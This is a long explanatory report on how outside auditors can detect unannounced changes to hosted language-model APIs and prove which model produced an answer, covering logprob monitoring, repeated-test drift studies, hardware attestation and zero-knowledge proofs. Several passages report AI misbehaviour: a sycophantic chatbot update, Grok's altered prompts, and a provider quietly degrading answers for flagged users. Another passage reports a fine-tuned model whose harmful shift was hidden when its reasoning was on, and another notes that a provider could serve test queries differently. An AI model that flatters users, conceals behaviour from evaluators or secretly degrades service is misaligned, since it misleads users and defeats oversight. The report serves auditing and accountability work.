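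*API-TAIL* can't help the insurer, because harbor-2's weights are private. The insurer can only compare the API's current answers with its past ones, and partial changes are hard to detect this way too. If harbor-2's provider tries a new model on 5% of requests, the average difference of 0.10 in the logprob example shrinks to 0.005, which ordinary fluctuations would probably hide. If the provider instead gives the new model to some customers for all their requests, an auditor with one account will probably see no change. A provider could also treat recognisable test queries differently, which would make any of these tests less reliable.

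### Detectable changes and important ones

Detecting a change doesn't show that anyone is worse off. When Zhu and colleagues tested a model served by Hugging Face, equality testing flagged the endpoint every time because the API left out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the endpoint only 21% of the time. The missing space was a real difference and might break some customers' software, but it didn't affect the quality of the answers.

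Gao and colleagues compared their measure of the distance between models with gaps in accuracy on programming problems. Distance explained about 39% of the variation in those gaps (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models were far apart but had similar accuracy, often because both failed most of the problems in different ways. A large distance is therefore a reason to look more closely, but the insurer can't use it to predict how many more errors to expect.

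More sensitive tests make this problem worse. Logprob tracking can respond to a single step of training or to new hardware, and its results don't show which one caused the change. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, since even a small one can prevent researchers from reproducing a result. They also suggest using the method as a cheap alarm that prompts a more thorough investigation. The insurer would then grade 720 new summaries only after an alarm, and compare them with 720 it had saved earlier.

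Whoever does the grading should measure something that matters to customers and state how large a change they could have missed. Suppose the insurer grades 720 summaries in each period and finds 94% accurate both times. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so accuracy could have fallen by that much. Detecting a change in rare failures takes even more data. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. By the same formula as before, confirming such a rise would take about 4,000 answers from each version.

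Kaplan's own method is based on how laboratories check their scales. It first compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. It then tests models deliberately altered by known amounts, to see how small a shift it can detect. The questions cover behaviour such as seeking extra resources, accepting human oversight and refusing harmful requests, and another AI model grades the answers. The method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. A single overall score would have missed the change, because it was concentrated in only some types of behaviour.

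For one of the altered models, the result depended on whether reasoning was switched on. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers with reasoning on looked no different from those of a version trained only on correct advice. When reasoning was switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. The experiment used one small reasoning model and deliberately harmful training, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial services. But it suggests that when a provider shortens a model's default thinking time, as OpenAI did in January 2026, an auditor should repeat the behavioural tests even if the weights haven't changed.

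## Unannounced changes found in live services

Researchers have used two of these tests, logprob tracking and border inputs, to watch commercial services for weeks or months. They found dozens of changes, mostly at hosts that serve open models, but could rarely learn what had changed. The causes are clearer in a few incidents that providers later explained, usually after users had complained. Several researchers also report that snapshots, which should have stayed the same, began to behave differently, though the evidence is much stronger in some reports than in others.

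### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

For more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt every hour to endpoints from ten providers. They followed 189 endpoints for an average of about 12 weeks each, or 42.8 endpoint-years in total, and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of them.

They needed a very strict threshold because they ran so many tests. Each hour, they compared an endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, which makes about 375,000 tests over 42.8 endpoint-years. The usual 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 19,000 false alarms. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 37, as many as the changes they reported.

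They therefore used the strict rule described earlier, which required a shift to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A shift of 1.0 changes a token's probability by a factor of 2.7, for example from 30% to 11%.

Most of the 37 are therefore probably real changes in output, but the count gives little information about smaller ones. The shift of 0.10 in the earlier worked example would have been too small to count. The tests might also have missed a new model that a provider introduced gradually over ten days, because each test covered only two days of responses.

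| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years watched | Yearly rate per endpoint | Number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
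| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is slightly higher than the number of separate events because two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This partly reflects which endpoints the researchers could monitor. OpenAI, xAI and Azure account for 11.3 of the 42.8 endpoint-years. If all their endpoints served closed models, open-weight models still changed about four times as often, at about 1.08 changes per endpoint-year compared with 0.27 for closed models.

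A host can change the other components of a served model even when the model's weights are published. Customers might not expect such changes, since anyone can check the published weights.

The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, whereas the average rate would have produced about six. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's API was more stable than most hosts' services during those months. Some changes may still have gone undetected, because OpenAI says it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and small effects would have fallen below the threshold. The absence of detected changes at Hyperbolic and DeepSeek is much weaker evidence of stability, because Hyperbolic would have had only one or two changes at the average rate and the researchers followed DeepSeek's single endpoint for about five weeks.

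The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 was one of the OpenAI endpoints that showed no change between June and December 2025. Azure's gpt-4o endpoint showed a change over the same months. Azure may have altered its own service or moved to a newer version of the model, but the logprobs aren't enough to tell which.

The flagged changes also probably differed in importance. On Crusoe's endpoint for DeepSeek R1, the most likely first token of an answer changed. On one Chutes endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer. Fireworks's endpoint for a version of DeepSeek V3 changed three times between June and December 2025, so a customer who had tested it in June would have had to repeat the test three times to keep the results current.

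In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some providers about changes detected in their services. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the 37 remain suspected changes.

Chauvin and colleagues describe these shifts as undocumented. That may be true of most of them, but the paper reports no systematic comparison with the hosts' changelogs.

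Few people have tried this kind of monitoring, partly because older methods were expensive. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran standard tests on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Eight changes in 23 days

The second study used border inputs, which also work on APIs that don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues began with 93 of the cheaper endpoints on OpenRouter, found suitable prompts for 53, and queried those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026.

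They looked for lasting changes, in which the average distance from the original answers stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least as long. As in the earlier example, 0.5 means that a tied prompt now always gives the same answer. Sampling luck would almost never produce such a pattern for four days. But the rule misses changes that a host reversed within four days and changes made very early or late in the study.

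Eight endpoints met the condition. At that rate, an endpoint would change about 2.4 times a year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. But the second study covered cheaper endpoints for only three weeks, and border inputs can reveal much smaller changes than the first study's threshold allowed. They might even reveal a lasting change in how busy a server is, since the split between two tied tokens depends partly on batching. The higher rate therefore doesn't mean that hosts had become less stable.

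One of the eight changes has a clear explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which, judging by the names, has twice as many parameters. Together AI recorded the date and the replacement in its public changelog, so this was not a silent update by the definition used here.

Two of the other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that other hosts may have made a similar swap. This is a guess based on timing, and even if it is right, customers of the other two hosts were not notified by Together's changelog. The paper does not explain the remaining five changes.

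Counting silent updates therefore requires detecting each change and then searching for a dated notice from the company that made it. Neither study did this search for every alarm, so the share of detected changes that went undisclosed is still unknown.

### Incidents that providers later explained

The two studies could not have detected the best-known changes of 2025. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update and the changes to xAI's chatbot Grok affected consumer applications, which neither study monitored. The faults at Anthropic that summer affected its API, but Anthropic was not among the ten providers in the logprob study, and the border-input study had not yet begun.

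ChatGPT users noticed the GPT-4o update within a weekend and posted examples of the model praising obviously bad ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, a day before it began withdrawing the update. The problem surfaced quickly because a great many people saw the same behaviour and could often recognise it from a single answer.

Anthropic's faults took much longer to identify. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. At that rate, it would have affected about 16 of the insurer's 2,000 daily letters, too few for anyone reading the summaries to see a pattern. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the fault worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% within days.

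Chauvin and colleagues cite three bugs in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks. Users complained, but the bugs caused different symptoms for different people, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic published its technical explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug began.

In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and in July it posted antisemitic remarks. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Many of Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could compare them,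 and xAI explained each incident within days.

The most clearly explained case of 2026 is the decline of Claude Code, described earlier. The first of its three causes took effect on 4 March, and the last remaining one was removed 47 days later, on 20 April. Only the first, the lower default effort, came with a notice at the time.

A case from September 2026 is harder to explain. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a study that asked several chatbots the same political questions every day. Each day it also asked Claude Sonnet 5 for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The model answered January 2026 on 23 days. It answered the end of August 2026 on six days between 18 and 24 September, and on 28 September it gave both answers at different times.

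Models often get their own cutoff wrong, so the new date alone would be weak evidence of a change. But on those six days the model also wrote comments about 16% longer, judged the proposed reforms less contested and their effects smaller, and gave actions a score of zero about twice as often.

The study suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. The model wasn't the next release, Sonnet 5.5, which gave a cutoff of June 2026 when it appeared on 28 September. Anthropic may have been testing an unreleased model, or it may have edited the system prompt, which can specify the cutoff a chatbot reports and could also affect the length of its comments. In either case, someone who asked for a political judgment on 20 September would probably have received a somewhat different one a week earlier.

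Users noticed the GPT-4o and Grok changes because the answers were strange and easy to share. If harbor-2 started leaving an exclusion clause out of one summary in fifty, each customer would see a few mistakes and have no reason to connect them.

### Claims of drift under a fixed name

A 2023 study of ChatGPT by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did much to spread the idea that hosted models change over time. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June of that year. According to Facchini, the same model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently between the two tests.

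Chauvin and colleagues point out, however, that OpenAI offered the March and June versions as explicitly different models, under separate dated names. The study comparing them is useful history for anyone who relies on an alias, but it doesn't show that a snapshot changed. More recent studies have tested for such changes by sending the same questions to one snapshot months apart.

Facchini tested gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 September 2025 and again exactly a year later. Each time, the model received 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a start-up. The pitch stayed the same, but the founder's name and university varied. Founders from elite universities received about €17,000 more on average than other founders in the first test and about €13,000 more in the second. Founders with French names received more than those with White American names in the first test, but not in the second.

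The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so they can't explain the difference. A joint test of nine such effects gave a p-value of 0.005, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 times. But no single effect changed significantly once Facchini corrected for testing nine of them and for using only 36 founder names. The study is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but it doesn't reliably show which bias grew or shrank.

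A repeat five weeks after the second test detected no change, which suggests that the model doesn't vary this much from week to week. Of the nine effects, four changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks, but three changed by about the same amount in both periods, so the repeat helps rule out short-term variation for only some of them.

In 2025 Facchini did not save the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that the first test used this snapshot is the program that sent the requests. The test probably did use it, but it's still impossible to tell from the answers whether OpenAI changed how it runs the model or put a different model behind the name.

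Of the five models Facchini tested again after five weeks, three showed no change that remained after the corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities seemed to fall by half, but it had changed almost as much between the first and second halves of the September test. A researcher with only one test from each month could have mistaken this instability for an update.

The change in Claude Fable 5.1 did remain after the corrections. Its preference for elite founders grew from about €37,000 to about €71,000. But during the October test, the first five rounds of questions took 48 minutes and the next twenty took only 18, so the model was answering about ten times as fast. The October answers also varied more than the September ones. The service may have changed in the middle of the test, but neither the answers nor Anthropic's documents show how.

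**Claude Sonnet 4.6, June and August 2026.** The clearest evidence of a change under a snapshot comes from Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how the form of a question affects a model's answers to moral dilemmas. Huang compared 768 matched trials from two periods about seven weeks apart, all using the undated name that Anthropic documents as a snapshot. Several things had changed:

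- When Huang requested a low level of thinking, the model had thought before 59% of its answers in June. In August it never did.
- With thinking switched off, the effect of the order in which the options appeared roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale where zero means no effect.
- The model began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary medicine.

Another measure, the effect of asking whether the model approved or opposed an action, was −0.273 in both periods. An auditor tracking only that measure would have detected no change.

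Chance is a poor explanation for these results. The order effect is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, and Huang does not treat its size as precise, but two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. A fall from 59% to zero is also far larger than the variation Huang found by repeating identical prompts to Claude models two to four weeks apart, where 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers agreed.

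A more serious concern is that Huang sent these requests through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own text to every request. Huang checked that only the date and the program's version number had changed in this text. The model could read both, so the August requests differed slightly from the June ones. A later date might change a few answers slightly, but it is hard to see why it would stop the model from thinking altogether.

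A change in how Anthropic runs the model fits the results better. Anthropic's promise about snapshots doesn't cover routing, filters or sampling. Without any change to the weights, a stricter filter could explain the refusals, and a new rule about when the model thinks could explain the first result. Huang found no announcement of either change and does not claim to know the cause.

This update would matter to a customer who had chosen low effort after testing it in June, although Anthropic describes the differences such updates can make as minor. By August, the same setting produced no thinking at all. Requesting maximum effort brought back about 80% of the earlier volume of thinking, but spread it over every answer instead of 59% of them.

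**GPT-4o, May and June 2026.** *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) makes a bolder claim on much weaker evidence. Liu studied how one model's preferences can shape another model's behaviour. A DeepSeek model answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as working step by step or reasoning from first principles. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 then compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline strategy. Strategies became more likely to be used in later rounds if they won and less likely if they lost.

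Liu's main result is a "coupling" score for how much training on one kind of task affects the strategies the model then learns for another. Zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. The score averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

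A fault in the experiment is at least as plausible. The program picks strategies at random and adjusts their weights after every verdict, so the weights should end up slightly different each time even if the judge has no preferences. Scores of exactly zero in every run suggest that the weights never moved, as would happen if the program received no usable verdicts. The June zeros look much like those from a GPT-4o run elsewhere in the paper, which scored zero on both preference and accuracy and which Liu excluded as a data artefact.

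The requests also went through an intermediary called api2d instead of straight to OpenAI, so the intermediary could have made any change to the model. On 27 June Liu requested the same snapshot through a second intermediary, and the strong effect returned in all ten runs, with average scores between about 0.95 and 1.25. If OpenAI had altered the snapshot, it would have had to reverse the change within weeks.

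The paper contradicts itself about whether anyone checked OpenAI's own API. It lists the 27 June test, which used the second intermediary, as a completed "official API replication", but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one. The logprob study can't resolve the question either, because its record of this snapshot ends in December 2025. This evidence is not enough to count the June result as a silent update by OpenAI.

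Some repeated tests find no clear change. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) reports that researchers gave gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 the same 164 programming tasks in April and May 2026 and again in August, and found no strong evidence of drift. They needed to rule out a change in the model because their main study compared results collected in different months.

The repeat could rule out only a fairly large change. The model had failed just 11 of the tasks the first time. By the formula used earlier for harbor-2's summaries, comparing 164 answers from each period can reliably detect a fall of about ten percentage points or more, although reusing the same tasks makes the test somewhat more sensitive. The test would probably have missed a change in tone or in what the model refuses.

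Huang recommends that anyone who combines answers from different dates repeat part of the original test and report how much the results changed. This takes little work if the researcher has kept the original prompts, settings and returned model names. In Liu's case, sending a few of the same requests directly to OpenAI in June would have shown whether the problem was in the snapshot or in the route used to reach it.

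## Proving which model gave an answer

Huang showed that Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved differently in August than in June, but could not tell whether Anthropic had changed a filter, a setting or the weights. Every test that relies on answers alone has this problem, because different changes can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues point out, for instance, that a low benchmark score could come from a cheaper model or only from an undisclosed higher temperature.

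A test that finds no difference doesn't prove that nothing changed. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of quantized copies, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked about their size or precision, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. When a system prompt told other companies' models that they were Llama, made by Meta, they usually said they were.

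Dana's auditor has an easier job, because any computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger can supply the exact bytecode at an address. The auditor can compare the code at C with the code at B byte by byte, with no margin of error. The comparison also helps to identify the kind of change, because the ledger stores code and data separately. If withdrawals cost more but the code is identical, the auditor knows to look for a changed fee in the stored data. If an explorer displays the wrong code address, the auditor can still find the right one by reading the storage slot directly.

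Nobody outside the provider can download harbor-2 and do the same. Several methods can serve as substitutes, but each covers only part of the served model and requires the insurer to trust someone.

### Hashes and published settings

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and in practice nobody can construct two files with the same code. Harbor-2's provider could easily publish a hash of the model's weights. The insurer couldn't check the hash without the weights file, so it would have only the provider's word that the hash was correct. But if a regulator or court later inspected the weights, the provider couldn't pass off a different file as the one it had hashed.

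The host Replicate keeps old deployments available under their content hashes. An evaluator can note the hash when testing a model and use it to request the same version a year later. This avoids the problem with deepseek-chat, a name that was reassigned to a new model. Abraham and Bucknall say the evaluator can verify that the served files are bit-for-bit identical to the tested ones. That seems too strong, because the evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash refers to.

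Of the seven hosts, only Together AI states the numerical precision of its models. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the others could do so but have chosen not to. However, Together AI's statement covers only one setting, and customers cannot verify it.

### A matching hash and a changed prompt

Suppose harbor-2's provider publishes a hash of the model's weights, and an auditor with access to its servers confirms every day that they are running the file with that hash. The provider then adds an instruction to the system prompt to keep summaries under 100 words. The hash still matches because the weights have not changed, but some summaries now leave out an exclusion clause, and the insurer's tests detect a change.

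The matching hash rules out new weights, which is useful. It doesn't tell the insurer whether the cause is the prompt, a filter, the router, the thinking time or the hardware. If the provider also published a hash of the system prompt, that code would change on Wednesday, and the insurer would know which component had changed and when without reading the prompt. (A short prompt is easier to guess than a weights file, so the provider would need to mix a secret random number into the hash and keep that number the same from day to day.)

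Even with the full text of the new line, the insurer could not be sure of its effect. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI safe requires more than constraining its instructions* explains that the same instruction can produce different results depending on its phrasing, the length of the context and the other safeguards in place. The insurer would still have to grade summaries to learn how many exclusion clauses were missing.

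A provider can change a model's answers without replacing its weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an example from the system card for Claude Fable, which Anthropic published on 9 June 2026. If a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop advanced language models, Anthropic would make the model's answers worse without telling them. It could do this by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which shift the model's internal values while it runs) or lightly fine-tuning the model. The first two methods leave the weights file unchanged, so its hash would have been the same for affected and unaffected users. After public criticism, Anthropic began visibly sending such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

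Forethought points out that a company could apply such methods to one demographic group, or even one person. An auditor who checked the weights daily would miss this, so the insurer would need evidence tied to the answers it receives.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run software in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can also sign a report identifying the software it has loaded. Checking such a report is called attestation. Cai and colleagues describe how an API could use it:

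1. The main processor starts a sealed virtual machine and records hashes of the core operating system files as they load.
2. A program among those files checks the disk, which holds the rest of the system and the software that runs the model. A secure connection extends the protection to the graphics chip.
3. The software hashes the weights and checks that the model's name still goes with the same hash.
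4. The software creates its own encryption key, which customers use to confirm that they are connected to the sealed machine.

The software has to be open source, or customers won't know what the hashes in the attestation report stand for. The weights can stay private, and attestation would still show that the name harbor-2 refers to the same weights as before, though not how good those weights are.

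Sealing a machine slows it only slightly when it handles many requests at once. When Cai and colleagues served a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, sealing the machine reduced its output from 971 to 943 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, a loss of about 3%. The loss was 15% with one request at a time, but busy services rarely run that way. The test did not measure the slowdown for very large models, which need many chips working together.

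Attestation requires customers to trust the chip makers. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's H100 documentation excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the chip's protection. This exclusion is serious because a provider that runs its own data centre has physical access to the chips. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the method works only on particular chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic serves Claude on both of those as well as on Nvidia's chips, so this kind of attestation could cover only part of its service.

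Attestation would reveal the line added to the system prompt on Wednesday if the provider stores the prompt on the sealed machine's disk, because changing the prompt there changes the attestation report. If another server adds the prompt to each request, the report stays the same. The report also doesn't cover routers and filters on other machines.

Companies already use attestation, but largely to protect themselves. noze reports that Google's Private AI Compute service checks each machine against "internal reference values". If only Google holds those values, it can detect a tampered machine, but customers can't use the check to verify what Google is running. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a server releases encryption keys only to machines that started with the expected software. They described it as "just a sketch".

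Most companies today can show an auditor only a log of requests, noze says, and Amazon's Bedrock service leaves such logs off until the customer enables them. A provider could sign each log entry, but Song objects that a signed entry is still a statement by the party that customers are trying to check.

### Repeating the computation

If a checker has a copy of the model, the provider can supply evidence without special hardware. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends each answer with a compact fingerprint of some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. The checker runs the same text through its own copy and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

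The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, so a 300-token summary would need about 2.5 kilobytes. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every changed model, prompt and precision without a false alarm. Checking is much faster than producing the answer because the checker has the finished text and doesn't need to generate it one token at a time.

Token-DiFR, another method from 2025, compares the answer itself with a trusted reference run. The provider and the checker agree on a seed, the number that determines the random choices made in sampling. The checker's copy of the model should then choose nearly all the same tokens as the provider's, though rounding differences can change a close choice. If the provider had substituted a cheaper model, the tokens would differ more often. This method relies on the provider to reveal its sampling settings, which a checker using the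 tests described earlier has to guess.

Both methods could expose the line added on Wednesday, because a checker who used the old system prompt would get different numbers or tokens. A separate filter that blocked an answer afterwards would leave no trace in the model's computation. The larger problem, as Song notes, is that the checker needs the weights, the full text the model read and, for a same-seed run, the seed. For harbor-2, the insurer has only part of that text, namely its own letters and instructions. The methods are much better suited to checking hosts that serve open-weight models, or to an auditor whom the provider trusts with private weights.

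In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid running the model a second time. Their method ties a computation to a tag that should no longer match if anyone tampers with the computation. On a Llama 2 model, it added 0.97% to the provider's computing time, and checking the tag took 0.12% of the time needed to run the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also try to reduce the computation needed for verification, by checking samples of the model's computation instead of proving all of it.

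### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The provider publishes the model's architecture and a commitment to its weights, which fixes them much as a hash does but keeps them hidden. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider returns the answer with a proof, and the customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment. The customer doesn't need a copy of the weights and has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof.

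Such proofs used to be too slow to be practical for long answers. In 2024, zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. In early 2025, *TopLoc*, the preprint of the fingerprint paper, estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 days to check.

Two systems from November 2026 are far faster. Anthropic and academic collaborators released one, FlashProve. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other, which the company MoonMath built.

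| System | Largest model reported | Proving speed | Size of one proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per inference | About 0.2 MB | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | About 44 tokens a second | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | No |

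Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs a single H100 chip but processes requests in batches of 24, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes at the reported speed.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving still takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The provider also needs 39 minutes to prepare a commitment, which covers about 16 million requests. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

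If harbor-2 is as large as Llama 4 Maverick, and each letter and its summary together fit in 1,024 tokens, one H100 could generate proofs for the insurer's 2,000 daily requests in a little over five hours. Each day, the insurer would have to download about 38 gigabytes of proofs and spend more than nine hours checking them.

It could instead choose 60 replies at random after receiving them, and ask for proofs of only those. If a cheaper model had written 5% of the day's replies, the chance of picking at least one of them would be

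1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

Proving 3% of the replies would add about two to three times the normal GPU cost of the day's requests, compared with 70 times or more for proving all of them. This assumes that a proof fails whenever the wrong model wrote the reply, which FlashProve doesn't yet guarantee. Solberg explains that by default it checks only the single token most likely to follow a given stretch of text, so a cheaper model that chose the same token would pass. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard.

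FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short and still produce a valid proof. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, and has been used to prove sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. But Sable's proofs leak information about the weights, and an observer could recover all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. Sable is therefore suitable for open-weight models but not for harbor-2.

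Sable and FlashProve both prove that an answer came from a converted version of a model. Ordinary inference isn't exactly repeatable, so the developers replace it with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most probable token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. To prove its answers, a provider would have to serve the converted model to customers, and a safety report on the original wouldn't strictly apply to it.

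Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid this conversion. The provider runs its usual software, and the proof checks random samples of the computation, allowing for normal rounding. The commitment covers the weights, the number formats, the sampling rule and any hidden system prompt, so a prompt with Wednesday's new line would no longer match it. Filters and other models in the service need separate commitments.

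With the default thresholds, however, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic forms of cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would exceed these thresholds. Lowering them to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much work to prove an answer. The system is also still experimental, and one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

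None of these proofs covers everything that an AI agent does. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, point out that existing systems prove a single run of the model and leave out tools that the provider operates, such as a search engine. A provider could give harbor-2 invented search results and still prove that harbor-2 wrote the answer.

Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Its developers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. They tested it on Meta's model and released the code for others to examine. The release alone did not let customers of any commercial API verify the model they use.

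### Keeping the weights secret

Secrecy is a good reason to reject some of these methods, particularly Sable and the reference runs, but not all of them. Publishing harbor-2's weights would let competitors copy the provider's most valuable asset. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof that keeps the parameters private, including a version built for a DeepSeek model. FlashProve makes this approach practical for a much larger model. Secure hardware can also check a private file's hash without releasing the file.

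A provider may want to hide the model's design as well as its weights, but in the usual procedure the architecture is public. Song tries to conceal details such as the layer count and number format, and notes that even a failure to produce a proof could leak information. If proofs fail only for certain hidden calculations, someone could learn about those calculations by sending enough requests and observing the failures.

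A commitment also doesn't show that the weights behind it are good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* explains that a proof establishes only that some private weights fit the architecture and produce the answer. A provider could commit to a poor model from the start and give a valid proof for every reply. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) proposes proving a model's test results in the same way as its answers, though its demonstrations used only small models. If harbor-2's safety results and its summaries both came with proofs for the same commitment, the insurer would have the part of the chain of custody that concerns the weights.

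Cai and colleagues think the main barrier to attestation is getting providers to adopt it, and the same is probably true of proofs once they become cheap enough. A provider would have to pay for the proofs and could no longer change the committed parts of harbor-2 quietly, because every change would need a new public commitment.

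## Notice before a change: delays, retirement dates and legal duties

Advance notice of a change is more valuable than a record of it afterward, but only if it leaves the user enough time and something useful to do. If Dana learns on Monday that her vault's rules will change on Wednesday, she can take her money out under the old rules. By Thursday, she can only use a ledger entry or a dated changelog to find out what happened to it.

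### How a timelock works

Developers can enforce advance notice with a timelock, a contract that holds the power to upgrade another contract and makes every upgrade wait. Suppose Dana's vault now runs the code at C, and the administrator wants to replace it with new code at D. With a 48-hour timelock, the upgrade goes like this:

1. At noon on Monday, the administrator sends the timelock a request to replace C with D. The request appears on the public ledger.
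2. The vault keeps running C. Dana's auditor can read the code at D, and Dana can withdraw her remaining 8 ether under the old rules.
3. Anyone with the power to cancel the request can do so until it takes effect.
4. From noon on Wednesday, the administrator can tell the timelock to carry out the request. The next call to the vault then runs D.

The administrator can't skip the wait, because the vault accepts upgrades only from the timelock. DeFiner's *Delayed Upgrades* describes how a small project set this up by handing control of its three upgradeable contracts to a ready-made OpenZeppelin timelock with a 48-hour delay.

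A delay also gives defenders time to cancel a change that an attacker makes with a stolen key. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) catalogues 72 hacks of bridges, the systems that move tokens between blockchains. The paper gives the timing of seven hacks in which the attacker first made a privileged change, such as an upgrade or a new owner. In four of them, the attacker took the money within an hour of the change. At the project DIMO, the attacker took it 24 seconds after a malicious upgrade, too fast for any alert to help.

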